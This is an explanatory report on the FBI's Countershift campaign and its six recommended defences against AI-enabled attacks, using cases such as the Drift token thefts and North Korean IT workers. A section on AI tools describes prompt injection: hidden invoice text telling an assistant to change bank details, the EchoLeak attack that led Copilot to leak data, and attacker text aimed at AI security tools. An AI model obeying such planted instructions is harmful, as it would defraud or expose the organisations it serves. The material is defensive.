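Patel's phrase is accurate only in a narrow sense. Countershift is longer than Winter SHIELD and seems to be the FBI's first national campaign to concentrate on AI-enabled attacks against organisations, but it is the second campaign the FBI has run in this format within a year. The earlier campaign should help, because field offices can reuse contacts from the winter and drop types of event that nobody attended.

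### Money, staff and measures of success

Neither Caputo nor Otto reports a budget for Countershift. In May, six months before the launch, Patel asked Congress for extra money for the bureau's cyber work in general. If the campaign has no money of its own, field offices will have to pay for it from their normal budgets.

The reports also leave out how many agents are working on the campaign and whether they have put other duties aside. The FBI planned to have industrial control specialists in every field office. They would be obvious people to send to a water or power company, but the FBI may not have filled all the posts. An agent who spends December visiting businesses also has less time for the investigations that the campaign draws its lessons from.

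The launch reports contain no numerical targets either, such as how many organisations the FBI hopes to meet or how many should adopt the six actions. Without a target, it will be hard to tell in March whether 900 meetings would be a good result.

The cyber division's usual measures of success, such as arrests, are of little use for judging a prevention campaign. But one of Countershift's aims, faster contact from victims, is fairly easy to measure. The bureau could record how long victims take to call after discovering an intrusion, and compare organisations that had met an agent beforehand with those that had not. It would need to start collecting those times now, because victims may not remember them accurately in March.

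## The first three actions: faster response, machine identities and software updates

*As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) lists the six actions the FBI recommends for Countershift, each in one or two sentences. The first three deal with attackers who move quickly, steal the keys that programs use, or hide inside a supplier's update.

| Action | Shift | Countershift |
|---|---|---|
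| Defend at machine speed | Automated tools let attackers break into networks faster | Decide in advance who can act in an emergency, confirm after a warning that protection covers every affected system, and cut off an attacker who takes over an account |
| Secure machine identities | Attackers steal the passwords and keys built into software and online services | Know what each key can reach and how to shut it off |
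| Secure the software you trust | Attackers hide malicious code in updates from trusted companies | Check updates before installing them, and be ready to remove a harmful one quickly |

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public service announcement about attacks with ARTEX and similar tools, gave more practical detail on 5 December.

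### Defend at machine speed

Caputo described the first action as using AI to stop automated break-ins, but the FBI's own wording does not mention AI. The FBI tells organisations to decide before an emergency who has authority. According to Constantin, Leatherman added that they should decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service.

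The two versions could lead a company to spend its money differently. After reading the Axios version, it might look for an AI security product, while the FBI's list might lead it to ask first who may disconnect a server outside working hours. Automatic protection doesn't require AI, since a fixed rule can lock any account that tries to connect to 50 computers in a minute. AI may help spot less obvious signs of an attack, and the FBI recommends it for defence, but under the campaign's fourth action.

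An organisation can prepare by listing the steps it might take against an intruder and how much disruption each would cause if the alarm were false. Locking a clerk's account would interrupt the clerk's work for an hour. Closing the remote-access system would keep the engineers on call from connecting remotely, and disconnecting the computer that runs the pumps might stop the water supply. The organisation can automate the less disruptive steps and, for the rest, name one person and a deputy, either of whom can decide alone at any hour.

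CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued the day Countershift launched, similarly asks organisations to designate people for "preapproved and tested containment actions". Testing may reveal, for example, that isolating one server also cuts off the backups. The FBI goes further in its PSA, recommending that software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and that staff review these actions afterwards.

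Changing an account's password may not remove an intruder, because open sessions and tokens can keep working. Tokens are strings of characters that some services accept in place of a password. Defenders need to lock the account, end its sessions, revoke its tokens and then look for anything the intruder added, such as the extra credentials in the ConnectWise case.

### An invented example: a water utility at night

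The utility, people and times below are invented. An intruder using an agentic attack framework takes 2 hours and 50 minutes to go from choosing the utility to controlling an administrator's account. An outside monitoring service watches the utility's alerts. In one version of the example, the IT manager needs permission from two senior colleagues before she can lock an account, while in the other, software locks it immediately.

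| Time | The intruder, if nobody interferes | Response that needs approval | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 p.m. | Chooses the utility and tests its remote-access page | No alert | No alert |
| 11:40 p.m. | Logs in as a billing clerk with a reused password | No alert | No alert |
| 12:10 a.m. | Searches shared files and tries 60 other computers | An alert enters the monitoring service's queue | The same alert triggers a rule |
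| 12:11 a.m. | Continues searching | The alert waits | Software locks the account, ends its sessions and isolates the machine in use |
| 12:40 a.m. | Finds the backup program's password in a script | An analyst reads the alert and starts calling the IT manager, who is asleep | The analyst starts calling the IT manager, but the intruder has lost access |
| 1:20 a.m. | Tests what the backup password opens | The manager confirms the intrusion and calls the operations director | The manager reviews the lock and looks for other signs of entry |
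| 1:50 a.m. | Gains administrator rights | The director calls the general manager | The manager finds nothing more and keeps the account locked |
| 2:00 a.m. | Creates two spare administrator accounts | The general manager asks for details | The utility has no intruder |
| 2:20 a.m. | Starts copying customer records | The general manager agrees, and the IT manager locks the clerk's account | The utility has no intruder |

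With the approvals, the utility locks an account 130 minutes after the alert, when the intruder no longer needs it. Automatic containment takes one minute.

Letting the IT manager lock the account on her own authority would have been simpler and would also have worked. She would have done so at 1:20, half an hour before the intruder became an administrator. The FBI's stress on authority therefore makes sense even for an organisation that can't afford new software. But the manager could have been too late if she had slept through a few more calls, and this change would be no use against an intruder who spreads within minutes, as the one at the internet provider did.

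### When automatic containment fails

The example depends on an alert at 12:10. Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed, so monitoring software has something to detect. The FBI lists signs such as sudden bursts of traffic, rapid changes to requests that have just failed, and new account names that appear within seconds. Some ARTEX traffic includes the word "artex", though an attacker can easily remove it. A patient intruder who logs in once a day with a stolen password may show none of these signs.

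The PSA also includes a long list of internet addresses that attackers have used, but the bureau advises organisations to investigate an address before blocking it. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to a legitimate business in December. An automatic rule is therefore safer if it responds to what an account or machine is doing than if it blocks every address on a list.

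False alarms will sometimes lock out an employee who was only exporting a large file. Worse, an attacker can set off the locks on purpose. Mass password guessing like Storm-0940's could lock out the people who need to respond. An organisation needs a few closely guarded emergency accounts that the rules can't lock. It should also isolate a suspect machine without switching it off, to preserve evidence.

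Responding quickly is harder for small organisations. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos, who pointed out that whoever receives an alert at a small water utility at 2 a.m. may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the supply. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum, of the security firm ColorTokens, both want the federal government to help pay for round-the-clock monitoring that several operators could share. Reports on the launch mention no such funding. Without it, a utility can still list safe disconnections in advance, with the engineers who know the plant, and keep a paper copy by the telephone.

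### Confirming that every system is protected

The FBI also wants organisations to follow a warning through to the end. Suppose the FBI warns in a FLASH that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a certain router. A utility has to find every such router it owns, including any in rarely visited pumping stations, install the fix and check that the installation worked. It also has to look for signs of an earlier break-in, because the fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

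Federal agencies have a timetable for this. In June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and put off the rest. The accompanying guidance starts the clock when CISA adds a flaw to its public catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. For the most urgent cases, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, agencies should do the following:

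- within 2 hours, work out whether the flaw calls for an emergency response
- between 2 and 24 hours, save evidence that would vanish if a computer lost power, then install critical fixes
- between 6 and 24 hours, start containing the affected systems
- by 72 hours, finish a report on what happened and what to do next

The timetable is useful for checking a whole organisation after a warning, when most agencies that own the faulty product will not have an intruder yet. But containment starts at hour six, and an intruder who needs three hours could finish before then, so an agency that sees an attack in progress also needs the faster response.

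### Secure machine identities: the Drift thefts

In August 2025 thieves may have reached more than 700 organisations by stealing machine identities from one supplier. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owned Drift, an AI chatbot for business websites. Customers connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, which lets one program access another without a password. Anyone with a copy of the token usually gets the same access as the program it belongs to.

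*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert to clients from the law firm MWE, reports that intruders were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the chatbot's tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August they used the tokens, rather than the chatbot's AI, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025), citing Google, put the number of "potentially impacted" organisations at more than 700, so the number with confirmed thefts may be lower.

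*UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attackers also harvested credentials for Amazon's cloud and for Snowflake, a service that stores large amounts of company data. People sometimes paste a password into a support request, and the request then stays in the customer database for years.

On 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began, Salesloft announced that it had cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. On 28 August, Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), warned that the problem was wider and that customers should now treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. The security firm Wiz notes that the thieves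 had already read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

### What the FBI's advice would have changed

Drift customers who read Google's update on 28 August needed to know which other services they had connected to the chatbot. A company could look this up if it had a current list of its keys, showing which program uses each key, what it gives access to, who is responsible for it and how to revoke it. Without such a list, staff would have had to search every service the company used.

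The next step is to limit what each key can do. A chatbot that files sales enquiries needs to add records to the customer database, but it probably doesn't need to export all of them. If the customer or supplier had limited the token's permissions that way, a thief would have got much less.

In its PSA, the FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that have permission for a specific task. A stolen token that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who tries it two months later. However, the Drift thieves also took refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens when old ones expire. Shortening an access token's life does little good if a thief can renew it, so the service that issues the refresh tokens has to make those expire too, or accept them only from the supplier's own machines.

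Short-lived tokens also help less against an AI agent that is already inside the network. The FBI says the use of newly discovered credentials is a common sign of agentic attacks, and an agent that finds a one-hour token can use it within seconds. As long as the agent controls the machine that requests tokens, it may also request new ones. Expiration works best against thieves who collect credentials to use or sell later.

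The work is tedious, and some of it is risky because revoking a key stops whatever depends on it, which could include payroll. Some older programs accept only a permanent password. A large company can have thousands of keys, many created by people who have since left, so it makes sense to begin with those that allow changes to settings or access to sensitive data. Staff should also practise revoking an important key at a quiet time to find out what breaks.

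None of this would have protected the copies of the tokens in Salesloft's own systems. Jason Brown of iCOUNTER, a security company, told gHale that most programs for managing supplier risk rely on periodic assessments, which can't spot an attacker currently moving through a supplier. A customer can limit the damage from a key stolen from a supplier, but often has to wait for the supplier, or someone like Google, to discover the theft.

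### Closing the paths to critical systems

According to the PSA, AI-enabled attacks quickly link several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. The invented water utility had three such misconfigurations. Its remote-access page accepted a password alone, a clerk could read a script that contained another password, and the backup program had more rights than it needed. A security scanner might rate all three as less serious than a "critical" flaw on an isolated training computer.

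The FBI therefore advises organisations to start with weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems and sensitive data, instead of just working down a list in order of severity. The utility could trace such a path backwards by asking which accounts can administer its customer database, which machines hold those accounts' passwords, and who can log in to those machines. Deleting the password from the script would have closed the intruder's route at 12:40.

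CISA's directive for federal agencies sets priorities differently, based on whether the faulty system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and how much control it would give them. These criteria work well for a single software flaw, but they would miss the utility's chain of small mistakes, and suppliers don't publish fixes for passwords that people leave in scripts.

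Tracing paths by hand takes expertise, and the result goes out of date whenever someone adds an account. The FBI therefore recommends automated testing, which can search for these paths continuously, whereas a traditional penetration test might happen once a year. Defenders would need to keep the testing software away from equipment such as pump controllers until engineers had checked that a scan could not disrupt it.

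### Secure the software you trust

An attacker who breaks into a software supplier can add malicious code to its next update. Customers install the update because they trust the supplier, and some of their computers install it automatically.

A worm called Shai-Hulud spread in a similar way in September 2025, without attacking any single large supplier. It moved through npm, a public library from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of that programmer's own packages, which could spread the worm to anyone who installed them. In an alert on 23 September, CISA said more than 500 packages had been infected. The worm did this by following fixed instructions, without a language model to choose its next move.

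The second action would help here too, since publishing keys are machine identities. In its PSA, the FBI tells organisations to let only authorised people and systems use the credentials for publishing software. It also recommends turning off basic authentication, a login with a username and password, wherever publishing doesn't require it.

Before customers install an update everywhere, they can verify its digital signature, which shows that the file came from the supplier and that nobody changed it on the way. This check doesn't detect malicious code that an attacker added before the supplier signed the update. Next, staff can install the update on a test machine and watch for odd behaviour, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server. They can then give it to a small group of users, and later to everyone else.

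In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. The code could stay dormant for up to two weeks, so a two-day test would have found nothing wrong. Few customers could have checked the updates' source code either, because commercial suppliers rarely publish it.

That is why the FBI also wants organisations to be ready to remove an update. They need a record of which machines have it, a copy of the previous version, and a way to replace the software on all those machines at once. They must also replace any passwords and keys that the malicious code could have read. Deleting an infected npm package did not recover what Shai-Hulud had already sent out, and CISA told developers to change all their credentials. Going back to the old version can also bring back the flaw the update fixed, so the organisation may need to keep the system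 off the internet until the supplier issues a clean update.

### Testing updates or installing them fast

The third action seems to conflict with the advice to fix flaws quickly. A flaw stays open while a company tests the update that fixes it, and CISA warned in June that AI may shorten the time before attackers exploit such flaws.

That time can already be very short. Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04* reports that attackers exploited 28.3% of flaws with publicly available attack code within 24 hours of disclosure. Action1 sells software for installing fixes, so it benefits when fixes seem urgent. The figure also excludes flaws without public attack code, and the share for all flaws would probably be much lower. But when attack code is public for a flaw in an internet-facing system, a week of testing is clearly too long.

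Rushing updates can also cause problems, as the White House's explanation of the November outages suggested, so CISA sets different deadlines for different flaws. According to Inside Privacy, the directive gives agencies between 3 and 60 days, depending on the answers to the four questions, and lets them leave some minor flaws until the next major upgrade. Action1 argues that three days should be the outer limit for the worst flaws rather than the target. The rules are spreading beyond the agencies, because FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that vets cloud services for government use, requires matching rules by 7 December.

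A private company could sort its updates in a similar way. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in its customer website, it might test the fix on five machines for an hour and install it everywhere by evening. The test would catch an update that crashes computers, but not one that contains dormant malicious code. If even an hour's test is impossible, the company can take the website offline, provided it can manage without the site. It can wait a week or two before installing an update that only adds features. During that time, researchers who scan new releases may find anything malicious.

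Attackers could try to exploit the fast route by presenting a malicious update as an urgent fix. Before skipping the usual tests, staff can check whether CISA or another independent source has listed the flaw. A five-person business with no IT staff won't make this check and is probably safer leaving automatic updates on, because attackers exploit known flaws far more often than they compromise updates.

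## The last three actions: AI tools, identity checks and continuity

The campaign's other three actions concern the AI tools that organisations install themselves, the people they give accounts to, and the period after an attack has knocked systems out. In gHale's list they run roughly as follows:

| Action | Shift | Countershift |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and harness SI | Organisations connect AI tools to their systems and data faster than they add security controls | Use AI for defence, limit what the tools can do, and have a person approve important decisions |
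| Verify who gets access | Impostors claim to be applicants, employees or vendors, often with AI's help, and get real accounts through remote hiring or account recovery | Establish who people are before letting them in |
| Operate through disruption | An attack or outage can knock out the systems that recovery depends on | Plan how essential services will continue, and check that systems are safe before restarting them |

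Of the last three actions, only the one on identity checks responds to a change in how attackers work, which is their use of impostors. Organisations themselves create the risk from AI tools, and a failed router can disable recovery systems as easily as a hacker can.

### Secure and harness AI

An AI assistant is of little use to a company until it can read the company's data, so staff connect it to their email, then the shared files, then perhaps the customer database. Each connection may take a few clicks, but deciding what the assistant is allowed to do with the data takes much longer, and often nobody is responsible for that decision.

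The main danger is prompt injection, in which an AI tool treats text it reads as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. For example, someone could send a company an invoice containing white text on a white background that tells the company's AI assistant to replace the supplier's bank details. An employee wouldn't see the hidden text, but the assistant would read it and might follow it. In its PSA of 5 December, the FBI gave emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets as examples of material that could carry hidden prompts.

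In 2025 researchers at the firm Aim Security showed that this could work against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions from a company's own emails and documents. They named the flaw EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address. The employee's browser would then contact the address automatically, as if to load a picture, and send the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it and said it had not affected any customers.

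The FBI says any internal system that reads untrusted outside information must be "architecturally barred" from starting payments, modifying records or changing system settings without human validation. Telling an AI assistant never to pay anyone isn't enough, because a hidden prompt may override that instruction. The payment system itself has to reject requests from the assistant's account. The assistant could still read an invoice and prepare the payment, but an employee would have to approve the transfer under her own login.

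This rule would not have stopped EchoLeak, which moved no money and changed no records. The assistant only had to read private documents and send something out. Organisations also need to limit what each tool can read and where it can send data. The campaign's broader advice to limit what AI tools can do seems to cover this. For example, an assistant that sorts emails from the public doesn't need to see the payroll, and its answers don't need to load pictures from unknown websites.

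Human approval has weaknesses too. An employee who approves 200 requests a day will soon stop reading them. He may also see only the assistant's summary, which a hidden prompt can falsify along with the payment. He needs to see the original invoice and the bank details already on file, and to have few enough requests that he can compare the two properly.

Caputo's summary of this action mentions only the controls, but in its own wording the FBI also encourages organisations to use AI for defence. AI could, for example, sort thousands of overnight alerts so that an analyst sees the worst first. But a security tool also reads text that attackers have written. According to the FBI, attackers' programs may identify themselves to a website with reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". An AI tool reading the website's logs could therefore mistake an attack for a legitimate test,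 and an attacker could also use the same text to give the tool instructions. Such a tool can safely move an alert up the queue, but it shouldn't be able to delete one or switch off a protection.

All these limits take away some of the convenience the company bought the assistant for. They also apply only to tools the company knows about, so they don't stop an employee from pasting customer records into a chatbot on his own phone.

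### When software can act alone

The FBI seems to give conflicting advice, because the same PSA also recommends automatic containment. Locking an account is a change of settings, so the rule about human validation, read literally, would forbid an AI security tool that reads attackers' traffic from containing an attack on its own.

The two recommendations fit together if an organisation considers how hard a step is to undo as well as how much disruption it would cause. A water utility might divide its decisions like this:

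| Action | If it turns out to be a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| End one employee's open sessions | The employee logs in again | Software, at once |
| Isolate one office computer | Its user borrows another | Software, at once, with a review by staff afterwards |
| Lock several hundred accounts | Most of the office can't work | The manager on call |
| Pay an invoice into a new bank account | The money may be gone for good | An employee, after ringing the supplier |
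| Overwrite customer records | Staff must restore them, if the backup has them | An employee who has seen the original request |
| Disconnect the pump controls | The water supply may stop | The manager on call, with an engineer |

This agrees with Brett Leatherman's advice, which Constantin reports, to settle such questions beforehand. People still control the automatic steps, but they make the decision when they write the rule rather than during an incident.

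A simple rule also helps. Software that follows a fixed rule does not interpret language, so an attacker can't use a persuasive message to change what it does. An AI tool can suggest further steps, and a person or rule-based software can carry them out.

The dividing line will differ between organisations. Locking a billing clerk's account for an hour is harmless, but locking out a nurse who needs a patient's medication record may not be. Scale matters too, because locking one account is easy to reverse, while locking 400 in ten minutes would close the office. The utility could have the software pause for a person's approval after, say, the first 20 locks. That would limit the harm from a false alarm, but if an intruder really had taken over 21 accounts, the last one would stay open until the person responded.

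### Verify who gets access

An attacker who gets hired has little need to break in, because the company creates his account, sends him a laptop and explains how its systems work.

North Korea has used this method on a large scale. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public service announcement from 13 October, describes thousands of state-controlled workers who take remote technology jobs at Western companies under false identities. The North Korean government receives an estimated 85 to 90% of their earnings, which helps fund its nuclear weapons.

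A worker applies with a stolen or borrowed identity. If he gets the job, the employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it on and online. Investigators call a home with such machines a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad through remote desktop software or a small device that relays its screen and keyboard, so his employer sees a login from an American house. According to The Hacker News' *U.S. Shuts Down Over 40 Laptop Farms* (2026), helpers also open accounts at US banks and money transfer services to move the wages abroad.

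On 13 October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in a scheme that affected more than 70 US companies. Officers had arrested two of them. It also announced searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. The department did not respond when Greig (2026) asked whether the indictment and the Texas raids were connected, so the raids may not have closed the farms used in the scheme.

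The Hacker News reports that the scheme ran from about 2019 to July 2025 and earned the workers about $3 million. That averages about $43,000 per company, and the companies presumably got some work in return, so the wages may have been the smaller part of the harm. The FBI says such workers almost always take data, since most have orders to record their screens as proof of each day's work. Some have also extorted their victims.

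### What AI adds to the impostor's methods

AI helps at several stages of the scheme. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, still advises employers to look for clumsy language in an applicant's profile, but warns that language models can now produce convincing profiles and messages. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes AI-written résumés and the use of deepfake video (AI-generated footage that imitates a real person) in interviews. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June the security firm Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that relied on AI in interviews and on a US laptop farm.

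AI may change the economics most after the worker is hired. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) explains that workers use AI coding assistants to write mediocre code, so one person can hold several jobs without any employer noticing a problem. The number of companies a team can enter then depends less on how many good programmers it has.

The FBI's October PSA is mostly about human helpers. North Korean teams have responded to better detection by paying Americans, often people in financial trouble, to appear on camera, sit for interviews, lend their old social media accounts, and even take urine tests or give fingerprints. The teams now spread their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that they lose fewer in a single raid. Some pass the actual work to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. Deepfake detection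 software would not flag an interview in which a real American answers the questions.

A second North Korean scheme also uses real faces. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), a FLASH from 12 November, describes thefts of more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The hackers take over someone's account on a messaging service, read the old conversations, and invite that person's contacts to a video call on an imitation of Zoom or Teams that the hackers control. During the call, they play a video of a colleague the target knows, which they secretly recorded when they attacked that colleague. Posing as the colleague, they type that the sound isn't working and suggest a fix, which installs malicious software. They also record the target's webcam to use the video on the next person.

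The FBI calls the scheme FaceStealer and has seized over 900 of the videos. The hackers have begun to add AI-generated deepfakes of well-known figures in the cryptocurrency industry, but the scheme still relies "overwhelmingly" on genuine stolen video. They have also targeted programmers who maintain open-source software, and earlier this year they nearly compromised a major JavaScript library. An impostor on a video call can therefore lead to the kind of tampered update that the campaign's third action covers.

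The target in such a call recognizes the face and the account, and both are real. Calling back on the same messaging service would only reach the hackers again, so the target has to use a channel the hackers don't control, such as a phone number he already had. A simpler precaution is to refuse to run any "fix" that someone suggests during a meeting.

### Checking applicants without shutting out honest ones

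The FBI recommends "identity in depth", meaning several layers of checks and access controls that continue after hiring. It says no single sign can reliably identify a North Korean worker. Employers can require a passport, more than one form of identification, or a live check, and they can use E-Verify, the federal system for confirming that someone may work in the United States. These checks "raise friction", in the FBI's words, but workers forge documents for their stolen identities. The joint alert recommends in-person interviews to online job platforms, but also warns that stand-ins sometimes meet employers in person.

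Later signs may be more useful because they are harder to hide for months. These include unusually frequent changes to bank details and addresses, remote desktop software on a work laptop, and an employee installing programs unrelated to the job. Payroll staff see the changes in bank details and IT staff see the software, so they have to share what they find.

Many innocent people show one of these signs, and the FBI warns of "unusually high risks" of false positives. Suppose that 2,000 people apply for remote jobs at a company and four of them work for North Korea. A check that catches all four but wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 44 people, 40 of them innocent. If the company looked only at those who also failed a second, unrelated check with the same error rate, about one innocent applicant would remain. In practice the errors overlap, because an honest applicant who is staying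 with relatives may log in from an odd location and also ask for the laptop to be sent to a different address.

The FBI says that filtering out names linked to the scheme is unreliable, blocks qualified applicants and can hurt people whose identities North Korea has stolen. Holland & Knight advises employers to limit their legal risk by screening everyone in similar roles the same way and recording objective reasons for suspicion, such as conflicting identity data or an unusual request about where to send a device.

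Some impostors will pass every check, so it makes sense to limit what a new remote employee can access. A programmer can work with test data for the first few weeks, with no access to customer records. A company that suspects an employee can also get advice before confronting them. In July 2025 the FBI encouraged businesses to build a relationship with the Private Sector Coordinator at their local field office.

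### The help desk as a way in

Account recovery lets people back into their accounts when they have forgotten a password or lost the phone that receives their login codes. Because these users can't pass the normal checks, an attacker who successfully impersonates one can avoid those checks too. Even if a company gives every employee a security key, a caller who persuades the help desk to register a new key can log in without the original.

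Clorox, the American bleach maker, says hackers got in this way in 2023. In a 2025 lawsuit, it alleged that staff at Cognizant, which ran its help desk, had given a caller new passwords without verifying his identity. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility and said Clorox had hired it only for limited help desk work, not to manage its cybersecurity. If Clorox's account is right, the caller didn't need AI. But a cloned voice would make such a call more convincing where help desk staff know their colleagues, and AI would let one attacker call many companies at once.

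The help desk can defend itself with a return call, like the one the FBI has recommended to families since 2024. It hangs up and rings the number in the personnel file, or asks the employee's manager to confirm the request. For an account with privileged access, the organisation could require two people to approve the request, then delay activating the new credentials while the system alerts the account's owner. These checks are inexpensive, but they slow down honest callers. An engineer who loses his telephone on a Friday night may be locked out until Monday, possibly during an emergency he needs to fix. A criminal who has already taken over the employee's number through a SIM swap can also intercept the return call.

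### Operate through disruption

The campaign's last action covers cases where an attacker has succeeded or something has broken. Recovery plans often fail because they depend on the systems they are meant to restore. The plan may be on a file server that the attacker has locked. Staff telephone numbers may be in the email system, and the backup program may require a login that the company's central account system can no longer check. Customers of ConnectWise faced a version of this problem in October, when it suspended its backup service.

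An organisation can find these loops by picking one essential service and asking what it would need to keep that service running if each supporting system were missing. For a water utility, the essential service is clean water at sufficient pressure, while billing can wait a month. The utility might find that the pumps can be run by hand, but only two operators still know how, and the settings they would need exist only on the control computer.

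CISA advises infrastructure operators to prepare for working without internet access or outside support. Much of what an ordinary recovery plan relies on would then be unavailable. The contractor who usually logs in to repair the control system couldn't connect, online backups would be inaccessible, and some software would stop working because it couldn't contact its maker to confirm the licence. A utility would need its own copies of software and settings, printed instructions, radios or another way for crews to communicate, and people who have practised. If it shares a repair firm with 30 other utilities, it should also assume that the firm will be busy during a widespread attack.

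For a small utility, the cost is mainly staff time, including overtime for a night spent running the pumps by hand. A badly planned exercise could also interrupt the supply. Rehearsing one pumping station at a time is safer, and staff would still learn which instructions are out of date.

A complicated factory is much less able to fall back on manual work. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its computer systems after discovering an attack at the end of August 2025, and production stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that assesses the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The centre published this modelled figure in October, before production had fully recovered, so it is not a final total.

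Jaguar Land Rover bore more than half of the estimated cost. Suppliers and dealers bore much of the rest, and many of them were small firms that suddenly lost their orders even though no one had broken into their networks. The British government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers. AI is not known to have played a part in the attack, but the losses would have been much the same if it had, because they depended on how long the shutdown lasted, not on how quickly the intruders got in.

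The company itself had shut down the systems to contain the damage, and it may have been right to. A shutdown on that scale is a much bigger step than locking one account, and the decision needs a person with the authority to make it. The company could have contained the attack more cheaply if it had been able to cut off the affected systems and leave the factories running, but public accounts don't show whether its network made that possible. An organisation that wants this option has to separate its factory systems from its office systems long before an attack.

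Continuity planning could also help settle what to restore first. In late September, Jaguar Land Rover brought back its systems for paying suppliers, distributing spare parts and processing vehicle sales, which got money moving again before the production lines restarted. A company that has worked out this order in advance, and agreed with its bank and suppliers how to make payments by hand, might spare the firms that depend on it some weeks of hardship.

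The second half of the FBI's advice is to check systems before bringing them back, even though this delays recovery. Every day of checking at a stopped factory costs money, so managers will want to restart. But if the intruder left a spare administrator account, he can use it to get back in after a hurried restart. Staff need to rebuild important machines from clean copies, replace passwords and keys, and watch each system on an isolated network before reconnecting it. They usually have to restore the account system first, because the other systems rely on it to decide who may log in.

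The choice of backup depends on when the intruder got in. After an intrusion lasting many months, even a fairly old backup may contain the attacker's accounts or malicious software. The previous day's copy is probably clean if an AI agent broke in and locked the data on the same night. Investigators have to establish the date first, which requires logs that the intruder could not delete. An organisation without such logs may have to rebuild everything or accept that it doesn't know whether the intruder has gone.

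## The first week: reception, objections and further warnings

During Countershift's first week, CISA and the FBI each issued a new warning about AI-enabled attacks. Security companies mostly welcomed the campaign, and published criticism was scarce. Nobody could judge its results yet. The possible objections apply to any campaign of this kind, and some can be checked against earlier efforts.

### CISA's guide to agentic frameworks

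CISA dated its guide 30 November, the day Countershift launched, and emailed it to subscribers the next morning. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed to it. CISA calls the tools "agentic offensive frameworks" and gives five examples: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI.

CISA said that by November it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools in the United States. The victims were federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). "Numerous" could therefore mean a dozen incidents or several hundred. CISA's statement is still firmer evidence than the anonymous claims about ARTEX in November, because CISA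 handled the cases and confirmed that attackers used these tools against the federal government.

CISA's advice falls into three parts:

- **Reduce exposure.** Connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, limit what each account can do, and divide the network so that an intruder can't cross it easily.
- **Improve detection.** Store activity logs on a separate, protected system. Watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
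- **Prepare to respond.** Rehearse for this kind of attack, name the people who may contain it, and practise saving evidence such as copies of disks and memory.

Countershift's six actions overlap with this list but also cover hiring, tampered updates and an organisation's own AI tools. CISA links to the FBI's FLASH on ARTEX and to advice from Britain, Canada, Google and Microsoft, but not to Countershift, although CISA is one of the campaign's two named partners. An organisation that followed only CISA's announcements that week could have missed the campaign.

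Greig also reports that Canadian officials had dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after choosing a target. This could be the first independent support for the figure Microsoft published in October and the FBI repeated. But the wording is very close to Microsoft's, and the officials may have been describing some of the same intrusions.

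Incident-response firms told Reuters on 30 November that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. These firms sell help with breaches, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting an increase. As Greig gives it, the figure covers breaches in general and doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

### The FBI widens its warning

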